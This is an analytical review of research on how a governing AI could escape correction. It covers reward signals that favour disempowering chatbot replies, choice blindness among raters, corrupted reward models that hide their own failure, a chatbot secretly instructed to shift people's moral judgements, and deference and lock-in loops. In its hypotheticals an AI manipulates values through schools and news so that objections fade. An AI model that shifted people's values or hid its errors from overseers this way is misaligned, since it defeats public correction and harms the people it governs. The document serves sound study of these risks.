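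Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Using such ratings as the only reward in training would therefore be dangerous, because it would push the chatbot towards the exchanges most likely to mislead people. The researchers also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

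The ratings do not prove that any chatbot learned to manipulate people for ratings. Users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that some people may simply want to hand over decisions. Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell why.

Their search for actual harm bears more directly on hidden errors. They found signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and against their own values in 0.018 per cent. They found no case in which a user's moral judgements had been distorted, but they could detect one only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. People who had sent a message the chatbot wrote sometimes came back and said "it wasn't me", but a person whose values had shifted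 would have no reason to come back. Even among users who had adopted false beliefs, most said they still believed them and did not express regret. Finding no distorted moral judgements is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

### Choices that people don't remember making

Approval ratings can also go wrong before any training begins. Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has swapped one's choice for the alternative. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested for it among 50 online participants doing the kind of work that RLHF relies on, which was reading a prompt and choosing the better of two AI answers. In four trials per participant, Wu presented the rejected answer on the next page as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify the choice.

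The participants failed to detect 91 per cent of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none. One participant chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected answer in its place, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Some people may have noticed more than they reported, since 40 per cent showed some kind of awareness. But if a rater notices a swap and doesn't object, the wrong label still stays in the data.

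These participants had little at stake. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, people noticed between a third and a half of the reversals when the swapped answers were about moral and political attitudes. People would therefore probably defend strong convictions better than a passing opinion about a chatbot's answer. But a governing AI with slightly wrong aims would mostly be dealing with weaker preferences, such as how much argument a school syllabus should include, which few citizens feel strongly about.

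Wu then trained reward models on data in which some labels were deliberately wrong. Engineers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks a pair of answers the way people did. Flipping 10 per cent of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But the strength of a model's preference for the better answer halved when about 16 per cent of the labels were wrong for a small model, and about 33 per cent for a larger one.

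When half the labels were wrong, using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers worked no better than picking at random, as judged by a model trained on clean data. The corrupted model's own score for the chosen answer still rose with the number of answers, since adding answers can raise the highest score but never lower it. An engineer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement. Wu calls these failures "self-concealing". Statistical tests can find the corruption, but they require training several models or having a reference known to be clean, and standard practice provides neither.

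Replacing human raters with AI judges would not provide a standard free from influence. Wu told fifteen language models, calmly and falsely, that they had preferred the other answer. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4 to 33 per cent of cases. When the experimenter stated their choice correctly but pressed them to change it, the typical model did so about 91 per cent of the time. If a governing AI used other AI systems to check public opinion about itself, they might give whatever answer it leaned towards.

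This evidence suggests that people sometimes reward exchanges that may mislead them, and that the usual checks on feedback can miss serious damage. It falls well short of showing that an AI has changed a population's values to win approval, because nobody swaps raters' choices in ordinary training and the Claude study covers single conversations.

### Proposals to regulate the change itself

If no choice of self is safe, designers could instead limit how an AI changes people. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes five such constraints. An AI should not set a person's short-term wants against their deeper values. The person should endorse how things went when they look back at the end. The AI should not move preferences more than a limited distance from a baseline, or add to the factual errors those preferences are based on. When it is unsure what someone wants, it should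 keep that person's options open.

Among the hypothetical residents of Flint, a ban on adding to factual errors would protect Anna, who wrongly believes the water is safe. It would not protect Ben, who knows about the lead and no longer minds, because Kanwal and Tran exclude moral disagreement from the ban. The test of looking back would also fail to protect Ben, since he endorses the river water. Final reward has the same weakness, so protecting people like Ben depends mostly on the limit on influence.

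Kanwal and Tran define that limit by comparing people's expected preferences under the AI with those expected under the baseline, and adding up the gap at every step. Under a lasting authority, this sum would keep growing even if nothing further changed. If an AI moved people's values by one unit and they stayed there, the total would reach 50 after fifty yearly steps. Any fixed limit would eventually be exceeded, so officials would have to forbid lasting change or keep raising the limit. A separate cap on the size of the gap at any moment would avoid this.

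They do not claim a complete solution, and leave open how to measure the gap, how large the budget should be and which baseline to use. They also concede that no intervention is an inadequate baseline where people's preferences are already harmful, as with discrimination or addiction. In such cases the right AI might have to change people a good deal.

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind worry about the opposite danger, that AI will stop people from changing. They model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant that keeps a running record of its user's values and pulls the user towards that record. Meanwhile, society changes at a steady rate and the user tries to adapt.

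How far the user falls behind depends on how strongly the assistant pulls (α), how fast it updates its record (λ), and how fast the user adapts to society (w). The user ends up (α + λ) / (λw) steps of social change behind. At the default settings, with α and λ at 0.1 and w at 0.05, the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 for someone with no assistant. If the pull is five times stronger, the lag is 120 steps.

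The gap between the user and the assistant is only 1/λ, or 10 steps, however strong the pull. Users in the model use this gap to decide how much to rely on the assistant, so a user who is 120 steps behind trusts it as much as one who is 40 behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery makes it worse by hiding part of this small gap. In the model, the assistant's influence can therefore do three times the harm without giving the user any more reason to complain.

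Tomašev and colleagues propose that the assistant weaken its pull and update its record faster whenever its user falls behind society. That would require measuring how far behind the user is, and so deciding where the user's values ought to be. In their model, society always moves in the right direction. They admit that real societies do not, that the model cannot tell healthy change from harmful change, and that attachment to older values might protect people when a society begins to abandon human rights. If a governing AI ran the schools and the news, much of the change in society would come from the AI itself, and an assistant that helped its user keep up would be helping the user adopt the AI's values.

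## How far schools, media and chatbots can change values

An AI can gain by changing people's values only if those values can be changed. No AI has yet run a country's schools and news, but governments have. In a few cases, an accident of timing or geography lets researchers run a natural experiment, comparing people who received the state's message with similar people who did not. Trials of chatbots add evidence, but they cover minutes and weeks instead of decades.

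### What governments have managed

Between 2004 and 2010, China replaced the textbooks for Politics, a high school subject. The government had stated its purpose in 2001, when the Ministry of Education wrote that schooling should give students "a correct worldview, a correct view on life, and a correct value system". Provinces switched in different years, each starting with a new entering class, so students in the same province who began high school one year apart could study different textbooks.

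Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates who came from 29 provinces and had entered high school between 2006 and 2009. They used a method called difference in differences. Suppose the first class to use the new textbooks in one province trusts officials more than the class a year ahead. The researchers subtract the difference between the same two entry years in provinces where both used the same textbooks, and count only the remainder as the effect of the new ones.

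Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, thought them more public-spirited, and saw bribery as less common and less useful. They considered China more democratic and were warier of unconstrained democracy and free markets, as the government intended. The books did not measurably change students' sense of national identity. The government had also wanted to raise support for protecting the environment, but if anything that support fell. The students also invested less in stocks and bonds, but were not significantly more or less active in politics.

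The students were probably not just repeating the approved answers, because many said they had little trust in the police, the courts and local government. The new books had no effect on trust in banks, foreign investors or non-governmental organisations, so the students had not simply become more trusting or more polite. Results were similar on almost everything except free markets for students on the science track, for whom the Politics exam mattered little to university admission.

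The significant changes were typically 10 to 20 per cent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If the answers follow a bell curve, a change of this size would move a student from the middle of the old distribution to between its 54th and 58th percentiles. Cantoni and colleagues also estimated persuasion rates. A persuasion rate is the share of people who held the intended view after studying the new books, out of those who would not otherwise have held it. The median rate was 8 per cent, and more than a quarter of the outcomes had rates above 20 per cent.

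These rates are at least as high as most of the cited estimates for news media, such as 3 to 8 per cent for the American channel Fox News and 4 to 5 per cent for Serbian radio heard in Croatia. An independent Russian television channel had a rate of 8 per cent when it encouraged votes for opposition parties, but 65 per cent when it argued against the pro-government party. Pressure can also backfire, as it did when American officials tried to assimilate German-Americans in the early twentieth century.

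The Chinese estimate probably understates what a state can do. The comparison group had also studied a Politics textbook written for the Communist Party, so the estimate reflects only the difference between two official curricula. Both groups could read other views on the internet and knew that politics shaped their lessons. But students at one elite university may not represent the country, and much of what changed was belief about facts, such as how common bribery is. Like Anna, the hypothetical Flint resident who wrongly thinks her water is safe, a student who wrongly thinks bribery is rare might object after seeing good evidence that it is common.

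Nazi Germany went much further. Children had to attend school and join the Hitler Youth, whose official handbook gave 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) looked for lasting effects of this indoctrination among about 5,300 people of German ancestry in 264 towns and cities, using a general population survey from 1996 and 2006. They defined a committed antisemite as someone who chose one of the two most extreme answers on a seven-point scale to each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world.

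About 4 per cent of all respondents met this definition, compared with about 10 per cent of those born in the 1930s. After adjusting for education and other characteristics, Voigtländer and Voth estimated that people born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to be committed antisemites than other respondents, 3.6 per cent of whom were. The 1930s group's average score across all seven questions about Jews was only 0.35 points higher than the 3.15 average for other birth years.

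So a modest shift in the average went with more than twice as many extremists. Moving a whole distribution slightly can greatly change the number of people at its edges, and this would also apply to people who object to a governing AI. Suppose strong objectors are people whose opposition to the AI's aims is more than two standard deviations above average, which on a bell curve is about 1 person in 44. If schooling moved everyone 0.2 standard deviations towards the AI's aims, the upper end of the typical Chinese effect, the number of strong objectors would fall by about 39 per cent, though the average citizen would hardly have changed.

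People born in the 1930s were between 6 and 15 when the war ended, and they answered the survey more than fifty years after the regime fell. They had also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation as children, and comparing birth years cannot separate the effects of those experiences from the effects of schooling. But the increase was greatest in districts that had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914, which suggests that the message itself mattered. Voigtländer and Voth found much less evidence that differences in media exposure or Nazi party organisation mattered, and concluded that schools were probably more effective than radio or cinema.

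Indoctrination seems to work best on people who already partly agree with it. This is a problem for the hypothetical society whose AI gives public calm slightly too much weight. Most people already value some calm, so an AI that pushed them to value it a little more would meet less resistance than one that pushed them to hate it.

East Germany shows how long such a change can last after the government that caused it has gone. East Germans lived under communism from 1945 to 1990, and the border between them and West Germans had little to do with what people on either side had previously thought about welfare. *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schuendeln, 2005) compared the two groups in household surveys from 1997 and 2002. East Germans wanted more redistribution and state intervention, even after allowing for their economic incentives. The difference was largest among older people,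 who had lived under communism longest.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schuendeln calculated that East and West Germans would take one to two generations to converge completely, which now looks optimistic. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) reports that East Germans still favored redistribution more strongly than West Germans 27 years after reunification, and that convergence had slowed significantly. Evidence from people born after reunification suggests that parents were passing their preferences on.

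The German case shows only value drift, a lasting change in a population's values, whether good or bad, because favoring redistribution is not a mistake. It also doesn't show that propaganda caused the drift. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary of the research, quotes the economists as saying that indoctrination could explain the effect, but so could "becoming used to an intrusive public sector". If habit is enough, a governing AI could change people's values without indoctrinating them.

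### What a few minutes with a chatbot does

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to a chatbot for five minutes could change people's moral judgments. They showed 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong eight mildly bad acts, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. Participants rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot, and then rated it again. They rated all eight once more about two weeks later.

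For four of the acts, the researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to change the person's rating. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four acts, a control chatbot made small talk on subjects such as cats and dogs.

| What the chatbot did | Participants in the analysis | Rating before | Rating just after | Rating two weeks later |
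|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Made small talk | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings moved in whichever direction the chatbot pushed, and had not moved back two weeks later. The effect on how much punishment people wanted was weaker and less consistent. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the one that made small talk, and liked the two about equally.

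Teng and colleagues overstate this by calling it a change in foundational moral values. They chose the acts because people in a pilot study had rated them near the middle of the scale, without much confidence. One act was a player passing the ball only to close friends. Changing one's mind about that is more like failing to defend a passing opinion, as raters did in Wu's choice blindness experiment, than like changing one's moral outlook.

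The way Teng and colleagues assigned directions causes a less obvious problem. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give one closer to the average the next time, just by chance, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Since the chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle, this drift would look like persuasion. They tested for it by comparing each group of discussed acts with small-talk acts whose ratings had started on the same side of the midpoint. Immediately after the conversation, only the ratings of the discussed acts had moved, which is good evidence that the chatbot had an effect.

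The two-week result is less clear. By then, the ratings of small-talk acts that had started high had also fallen, while those of the discussed acts had stayed where they were. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between the two had narrowed, so part of the change that remained after two weeks would probably have happened without persuasion. The strictness result comes from only 26 people, and the paper gives two figures for its size at follow-up (2.069 in the abstract and 2.269 in the results).

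The small-talk comparison also cannot show whether the chatbot's arguments mattered, or whether five minutes of thinking about an awkward case would have softened people's views anyway. The researchers did not ask participants directly whether they had noticed the persuasion. They inferred that nobody had from the similar ratings for liking and convincingness, but people can notice an attempt to persuade them and still like whoever is making it. The ratings do suggest that a chatbot's likeability gives little warning of its influence.

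The second trial used chatbots that were not trying to persuade anyone. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, randomly assigned 200 American adults to talk to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or to read a fixed text summarising the three models' output. Each participant read three real dilemmas from an online advice forum and wrote advice on each. In one, a person was choosing between a better-paid job in another city and a partner who preferred to stay. Only the second dilemma involved AI. The researchers told the chatbots to act as a "thinking partner", recommend nothing and promote no values.

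After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire, rating from 1 to 6 how similar they were to various described people. The researchers combined the answers into a single score for personal focus: the average weight a person gave to their own independence, pleasure and success, minus the average weight they gave to tradition, security and the welfare of others. They first subtracted each person's average answer, so people who rated everything highly did not appear to have strong values.

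People who talked to a chatbot moved towards personal focus compared with those who read the fixed text, by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. Most of this shift came from giving more weight to success and status. Their concern for others hardly changed in the raw answers. After the third dilemma, which participants handled without AI, the differences had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant.

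Rahman and colleagues published their plan in advance, and their comparison group read AI-written text about the same dilemma, which is a much closer match to the conversations than small talk would be. However, the conversations took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think might explain some of the shift. The dilemmas were also those of strangers, and people may respond differently when their own job or family is at stake.

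The shift faded less completely than the final figures suggest. Between the second and third questionnaires, the chatbot groups fell back by 0.20 to 0.27 points, while the group that had read the fixed text rose by 0.11. So about a third of the narrowing of the gap came from the fixed-text group's rise. Answering questions about personal dilemmas three times may itself push people a little towards personal focus.

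### Why one effect lasted and the other faded

The two results seem to conflict because the trials measured different things. In Hong Kong, people rated the same eight acts each time, so someone who had accepted an excuse for the manager could remember it. In the American trial, people faced a new dilemma and new questionnaire items each time, so the effect could last only if it carried over from one problem to another. Changing someone's judgment of one case is much easier than changing the priorities they use to judge the next.

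The chatbots also had different instructions. The Hong Kong chatbot was told to argue for a target, while the American ones had no target but still shifted people's values. Rahman and colleagues point out that earlier attempts to shift people's value priorities, which mostly named or challenged particular values, had effects of about the same size. In one of them, researchers could still detect the effects of a single 30-minute session four weeks later. A person's deeper values usually change over years, but the values that come to mind during a decision depend on what the person has just been thinking about.

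Other experiments that the two teams cite are consistent with this. Conversations with the language model GPT-4 lastingly reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and GPT-4 beat human debaters on political issues when it had personal information about its audience. When researchers set up an AI writing assistant to favour one side of a debate, users' own attitudes moved towards that side. Most users did not notice, and warning them did not reduce the effect. An interactive assistant also changed attitudes more than the same suggestions in a fixed text.

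A governing AI may need only a temporary effect on people's values to change a society's decisions. Suppose citizens ask the AI for advice before every important choice, and each conversation makes them care slightly more about calm for the next half hour. Their deeper values could stay the same for decades while every vote and school board decision reflected the shifted ones. People could still find the error by not using the AI for a while, because their old priorities should return. This test would not work for the effects of schooling in Germany, which outlasted the governments that produced them.

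### One chatbot in every classroom

A national programme that gave every pupil the same company's chatbot would combine a state curriculum with private tuition. Textbooks are uniform, but teachers and pupils argue with them in different ways. A chatbot might provide some of that variety, because each pupil would have a different conversation.

Rahman and colleagues found less variety than this suggests. They scored how similar messages were in meaning, where 1 means identical. One chatbot's replies to different people averaged about 0.88 to 0.90, while the people's own messages averaged 0.49 to 0.56. Buying from several companies would not necessarily add variety, since all three models moved people in nearly the same direction. The researchers think this may be because the models share the outlook of Western, educated and wealthy societies, which the models resemble in other tests, but the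 trial did not test this explanation.

Teachers might not see the change in their pupils' essays, which could still contain many different opinions and no obvious sign of a common push. Participants' values moved in a common direction, and each participant picked up words and ideas from their own conversation, but their advice did not become detectably more alike. When the researchers mapped the advice by meaning, the choice of dilemma explained 81 per cent of the variation, while whether someone had used a chatbot, and which one, explained 0.6 per cent.

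Pupils' opinions of the chatbot would not help much either. In the trial, people's ratings of how good, likeable or trustworthy their chatbot was did not significantly predict how far their values had moved. A ministry that judged its programme by pupil satisfaction could get excellent results whether or not the chatbot was changing pupils' values.

These trials covered adults, and no conversation lasted more than ten minutes. They don't show how twelve years of schooling with a chatbot would change pupils' values, because the effect might build up, level off or provoke a backlash. A country could find out which happens by introducing the chatbot in different regions in different years, as China did with its textbooks, and surveying pupils with and without it. It would have to start before every school had the chatbot, while there were still pupils without it to compare.

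### Effects measured against rivals

All of these effects competed with other influences. Chinese students had parents, friends and the internet, and the people in Hong Kong who talked to a chatbot still talked to everyone else they knew. The estimates therefore show how much a school or chatbot changes values when people also hear from many other sources. A governing AI that also ran the news and public persuasion might remove many of those sources or lead them to agree with it.

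The earlier toy model gives a rough idea of whether effects of this size would let the error survive. Its institutions act only if complaint stays above half its starting level for 20 years, so the error survives if values close more than about 3.5 per cent of the remaining gap each year, or about 10 per cent over three years of high school. If one treats the Chinese persuasion rates as the share of the gap closed in those three years, the median rate of 8 per cent is slightly too low. Complaint would take about 25 years to halve, and institutions would correct the AI in year 20. At a rate of 20 per cent, which more than a quarter of the outcomes exceeded, complaint would halve in about nine years and the error would survive.

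This calculation is crude. Persuasion rates count people who changed sides, not how far they moved, and adults no longer attend school. Later classes may also respond less than the first, once the easily persuaded have agreed. But the result suggests that an AI could hide a small error without extraordinary powers of persuasion, since an ordinary textbook reform comes close to the threshold even when its readers can use the internet.

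No one knows whether removing rival influences would double the effect or multiply it by ten. Nazi Germany came closer to removing them than any other case here, yet only about one in ten Germans born in the 1930s were committed antisemites when surveyed. By then they had lived among other influences for half a century, so we can't tell from the surveys how many were committed antisemites in 1945, or how many would have been if the regime had lasted.

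## Deferring to an AI that is usually right

Textbooks and chatbots change people through messages, but a governing AI could also lose its critics without persuading anyone, just by having a good record. People defer when they adopt someone else's judgement in place of their own because they think it is more reliable. They often defer to doctors and weather forecasters, and they are usually right to. But someone who defers stops complaining, even when their own first judgement was correct.

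### Why a sensible person gives way

Suppose a governing AI answers yes-or-no questions about public policy and gets 95 per cent of them right. Each citizen, thinking alone, gets 70 per cent right. Everyone's mistakes, including the AI's, are independent of one another.

Over 100 questions, a citizen called Maria will disagree with the AI on about 32. On 28.5 of those the AI is right and she is wrong (0.95 × 0.30), and on 3.5 she is right and it is wrong (0.05 × 0.70). So when they disagree, the AI is right with probability 28.5/32, or about 89 per cent, and Maria should defer. If she always does, she will be right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent if she overrules the AI in half of their disagreements.

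All the other citizens can make the same calculation. When the AI is wrong, 70 per cent of them reach the right answer on their own, then drop it when they hear the AI's. A poll taken afterwards shows unanimous support for the AI, as it would if the AI were right.

A poll of people's first judgements would look very different, with 70 per cent disagreeing with the AI when it is wrong and 30 per cent when it is right. If seven out of ten people disagree with the AI, it is wrong with probability 61 per cent, and the majority view of 15 people is right as often as the AI is. Together the citizens had enough information to catch the error, but each of them sensibly deferred to the AI instead of relying on their own judgement. Fear of speaking out can also make dissent disappear, but none of them was afraid, and none of them changed their values.

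### What the calculation assumes

Maria has to know how accurate the AI is on the question in front of her. She could learn its record on questions whose answers eventually become known, such as whether a river will flood, but she will never learn for certain whether a government should have postponed a referendum. An AI that cares slightly too much about public calm might be right about nearly everything else and wrong whenever calm is at stake. If Maria assumes that the AI's 89 per cent accuracy on floods also applies to referendums, she will defer to it on the questions where she shouldn't. She could detect the problem by recording how often she and the AI disagree about public calm. Over 20 such questions, she would expect to disagree about six times with an AI that was 95 per cent accurate on them, and about 14 times with one that was always wrong.

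The calculation also assumes that people make mistakes independently, which is often false. Suppose that on three-quarters of questions 90 per cent of people are right, and that on the rest a common misconception leaves only 10 per cent right. Each person is still right 70 per cent of the time, so Maria's sum doesn't change. But when 90 per cent of people oppose the AI, it is usually because they share a misconception, and the AI is wrong in only about 14 per cent of such cases. The poll would still help people decide what to investigate, because the 27.5 per cent of questions it flagged would include three-quarters of the AI's errors.

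Things are worse if the AI shares people's misconceptions, as it might after learning from what they write. If it went wrong only on questions that most people also get wrong, then 90 per cent of people would agree with each of its errors, and whenever a large majority disagreed with it, the majority would be wrong. An AI that ran the schools would push a society towards this case, because children would learn its mistakes.

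### Information cascades

Economists have a related explanation for how a crowd can agree on something most of its members had reason to doubt. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, define an information cascade as a situation in which people do best to ignore their own information and copy those who went before.

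In their simplest model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be worthwhile or not. Each person has a private clue, which is correct with probability p, and can see what earlier people chose but not what clues they had. The first person follows her clue. If the second person's clue agrees with her choice, he does the same. If it conflicts, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose both adopted. The third person knows that the first clue was favourable and that the second probably was, so she adopts even if her own clue says no. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from her choice, and he and everyone after him are in the same position as she was.

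If clues are 70 per cent accurate (p = 0.7), there is a 79 per cent chance that a cascade has started after two people have chosen. The chance that the eventual cascade is correct is p(p + 1) / 2(1 − p + p²), or about 75 per cent, which is only slightly better than the 70 per cent each person would achieve alone. If people could see each other's clues as well as their choices, the evidence would accumulate and later people would almost certainly be right.

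Having a well-informed person go first makes this worse in one respect. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), considers a "fashion leader" whose clue is slightly better than other people's. If the leader is 71 per cent accurate and goes first, everyone copies the leader, and the crowd ends up 71 per cent accurate instead of 75. A governing AI that announced its answer first would be a fashion leader with an accuracy of 95 per cent. People would be right far more often, but they would never reveal their own information.

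Ordinary cascades break easily because the people in them know the crowd has little evidence, so one new public clue can be enough. A cascade behind the AI would be much harder to break. In Maria's society, she should stop deferring only after three independent public clues against the AI, on top of her own.

The 2021 review also describes two ways that private information can stay in circulation. First, some people overrate their own judgement and act on it when they ought to copy others, which lets everyone after them see what they thought. A few stubborn citizens might have the same effect in Maria's society. Second, people who can vary their actions by small degrees usually reveal some of what they privately know. After hearing the AI, a citizen who had first disagreed with it should be 89 per cent sure that it is right, and one who had first agreed should be 98 per cent sure. A poll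 that asked how sure people were could therefore recover their first judgements even after everyone had deferred, provided that they answered precisely.

### Counting the same evidence twice

So far the AI has learned nothing from the public. In practice, developers train AI systems on what people write and approve of, and people then consult those systems. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop can make a whole population confident of something false, even if the AI starts with no error.

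Their model has N members, one AI and N − 1 people, who are trying to estimate an unknown number. At each step, every person takes a noisy measurement and combines it with the AI's latest estimate. The AI then combines everybody's estimates into a new one and broadcasts it. Each member weights an estimate by its source's claimed confidence times a trust weight. The AI gives each person the trust weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI λ₂. A trust weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as no less trustworthy than one's own, and 0.1 means dividing the other's claimed confidence by ten.

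People mistakenly treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier estimates. They count those estimates twice, the AI learns the result, and they count it again. If the AI's confidence rises by one unit, each person's confidence rises by λ₂. The AI then adds λ₁ times that increase for each of the N − 1 people, so its own confidence rises by a further (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. If this number is more than 1, confidence grows exponentially. Real measurements add to it only at a steady rate, so they soon account for very little of it.

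Qiu and colleagues show that the population almost surely fails to settle on the truth when (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1, and almost surely reaches it otherwise. With 100 people and one AI, N is 101, so any two weights above 0.1 meet this condition. If both weights are 0.2, each unit of extra confidence comes back as four. If both are 0.05, it comes back as a quarter of a unit, and the extra confidence fades.

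Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each source less as the group grows, so the condition may be harder to meet in a country of millions than the population alone suggests. Suppose the AI divides its trust equally, giving the whole public a combined weight of 1. The condition then reduces to λ₂ > 1, which means that people trust the AI's beliefs more than their own, as Maria does with good reason.

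The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because any value other than the exact truth counts as false. The group's final belief depends mostly on its earliest measurements, so it could be very nearly right if those were good. (As printed, the theorem refers to each member's private estimate, but the proof is about the combined belief, and only that version makes sense.) It is more worrying that a population that has locked in a belief would be so confident that it would almost ignore new evidence, however large its error.

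The model also leaves out forces that work against the loop. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking and abilities that an AI gains independently of people, but leave open how these would interact with the loop. The people in the model also never talk to one another.

The researchers ran a simulation to see whether something similar happens with opinions in ordinary language. It had 100 agents, each played by the small language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents started with views taken from an online debating forum on four subjects, such as whether population decline is good for young people. In each round they consulted an "authority" that was described to them as an expert. It was the same model, and it knew only what the agents believed. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinion on all four subjects ended up near 0.9 or near 0.1, and this held across eight runs.

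The instructions may explain some of this. They told agents to take an unambiguous stance and not to call an issue complex, which would push moderate views towards the ends of the scale. The agents were also all copies of one model, so they probably differed less than 100 people would. The simulation therefore shows that the loop can produce agreement out of nothing, but it is poor evidence of how far real people's opinions would move. The same paper also looks for the loop in real chat records, which belong in the later discussion of measuring value change.

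### Should an expert's answer replace one's own reasons?

Philosophers disagree about what a person like Maria should do with her own reasons once she knows the AI's answer. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that the directives of a legitimate authority should replace a person's own reasons for acting, not be added to them. Linda Zagzebski extended this to belief. On her view, if you realise that an authority believes something, you should believe it too and let the authority's belief replace all your earlier reasons for and against it. Jäger (2015), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, calls this a "Hobbesian approach".

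The main argument for deferring is the AI's track record. If an authority is reliably more accurate than you, any compromise between its judgement and yours will lower your accuracy, as it did when Maria overruled the AI half the time. Zagzebski also holds that your reason to believe an authority doesn't depend on what it says. A citizen who defers in this way would therefore have supported the opposite answer just as firmly, so her support is no evidence that the AI's answer is good.

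Her test for when to accept an authority raises a further problem for a governing AI. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her book *Epistemic Authority*, a person should judge whether beliefs taken from the authority are more likely to survive their own careful reflection than beliefs they work out themselves. People whom the AI's schools had taught how to reflect would probably find that its beliefs survived very well.

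In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) accepts that some AI systems could count as authorities but argues that their answers should add to a person's reasons rather than replace them. He thinks the usual objections to full replacement are stronger for AI. An AI's success can make it look infallible, so users assume it has already considered whatever they know. An AI that also shapes what people see can entrench its own authority, and it seldom hesitates or contradicts itself in ways that would put people on guard. A doctor who gives up her own reasoning in favor of an unexplained diagnosis also has no other reasoning to take its place.

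Lange's rule is to defer by default except when the question is outside the area where the AI has proved itself, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the person knows something that the AI plausibly didn't consider. This is good advice for Maria, because it would stop her from trusting the AI on referendums because of its record on floods. It is less good as a rule for a whole society, because if everyone defers by default and forgets what they first thought, there may be no evidence of repeated errors. Maria could avoid this by acting on the AI's answer while keeping a record of her own.

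### Moral questions

It seems natural to take an engineer's word that a bridge is unsafe, but odder to take a reliable friend's word that eating meat is wrong without having any idea why. Alison Hills and Sarah McGrath gave different explanations of this oddity in 2009.

Hills thinks the person who takes the friend's word may well know that eating meat is wrong, but lacks moral understanding. Moral understanding means grasping why an act is wrong, being able to explain it, and being able to work out what to think about a similar case. She argues that this matters for acting well, so people have a reason to think moral questions through for themselves, even if asking someone else would be more reliable. Under a governing AI, there would also be a practical problem, because citizens who had accepted correct conclusions without the reasons would be unable to tell when the AI misapplied them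 to a new case.

McGrath questions how anyone could identify a moral expert. We can check a weather forecaster against the weather, but we can check a moral adviser only against other moral judgements, including our own. So nobody could establish that an AI is right about 95 per cent of moral questions, as the track-record argument requires. If Maria marked a 95 per cent accurate AI against her own first judgements, it would score 68 per cent, because that is how often they agree. If the AI's schools then brought her judgements into line with its own, it would score nearly 100 per cent without having become more accurate.

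Both arguments make the 89 per cent figure a poor guide when a dispute is about values, but neither shows that deferring on moral questions is always a mistake. A judge who knows she is biased against a defendant should probably listen to colleagues who aren't, and many disputes about what is right turn out to be about facts.

Whether people would defer to an AI about morality is less clear. They may rate its moral advice at least as highly as a professional ethicist's, according to research cited in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026). But *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) notes that people usually expect such advice to come from someone who understands human experience, and may be averse to getting it from a machine. That aversion would have some justification, since good answers in moral cases do not show that a system understands them, as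 *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. If Hills is right about what deference leaves out, a society could have mostly correct moral answers that no human or machine understood.

### How reliance weakens the people who check

The calculation also assumes that citizens stay 70 per cent accurate however long they defer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that they probably wouldn't. Their paper is about people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction. It draws on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able the operator is to step in when it fails.

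If citizens lose accuracy in the same way, deferring becomes more sensible while the poll of first judgements becomes less useful.

| How often each citizen is right | Chance the AI is right when a citizen disagrees | Share against the AI when it is wrong | Share against the AI when it is right | Citizens needed for a majority as accurate as the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 89% | 70% | 30% | 15 |
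| 60% | 93% | 60% | 40% | about 65 |
| 55% | 94% | 55% | 45% | about 270 |
| 50% | 95% | 50% | 50% | no number is enough |

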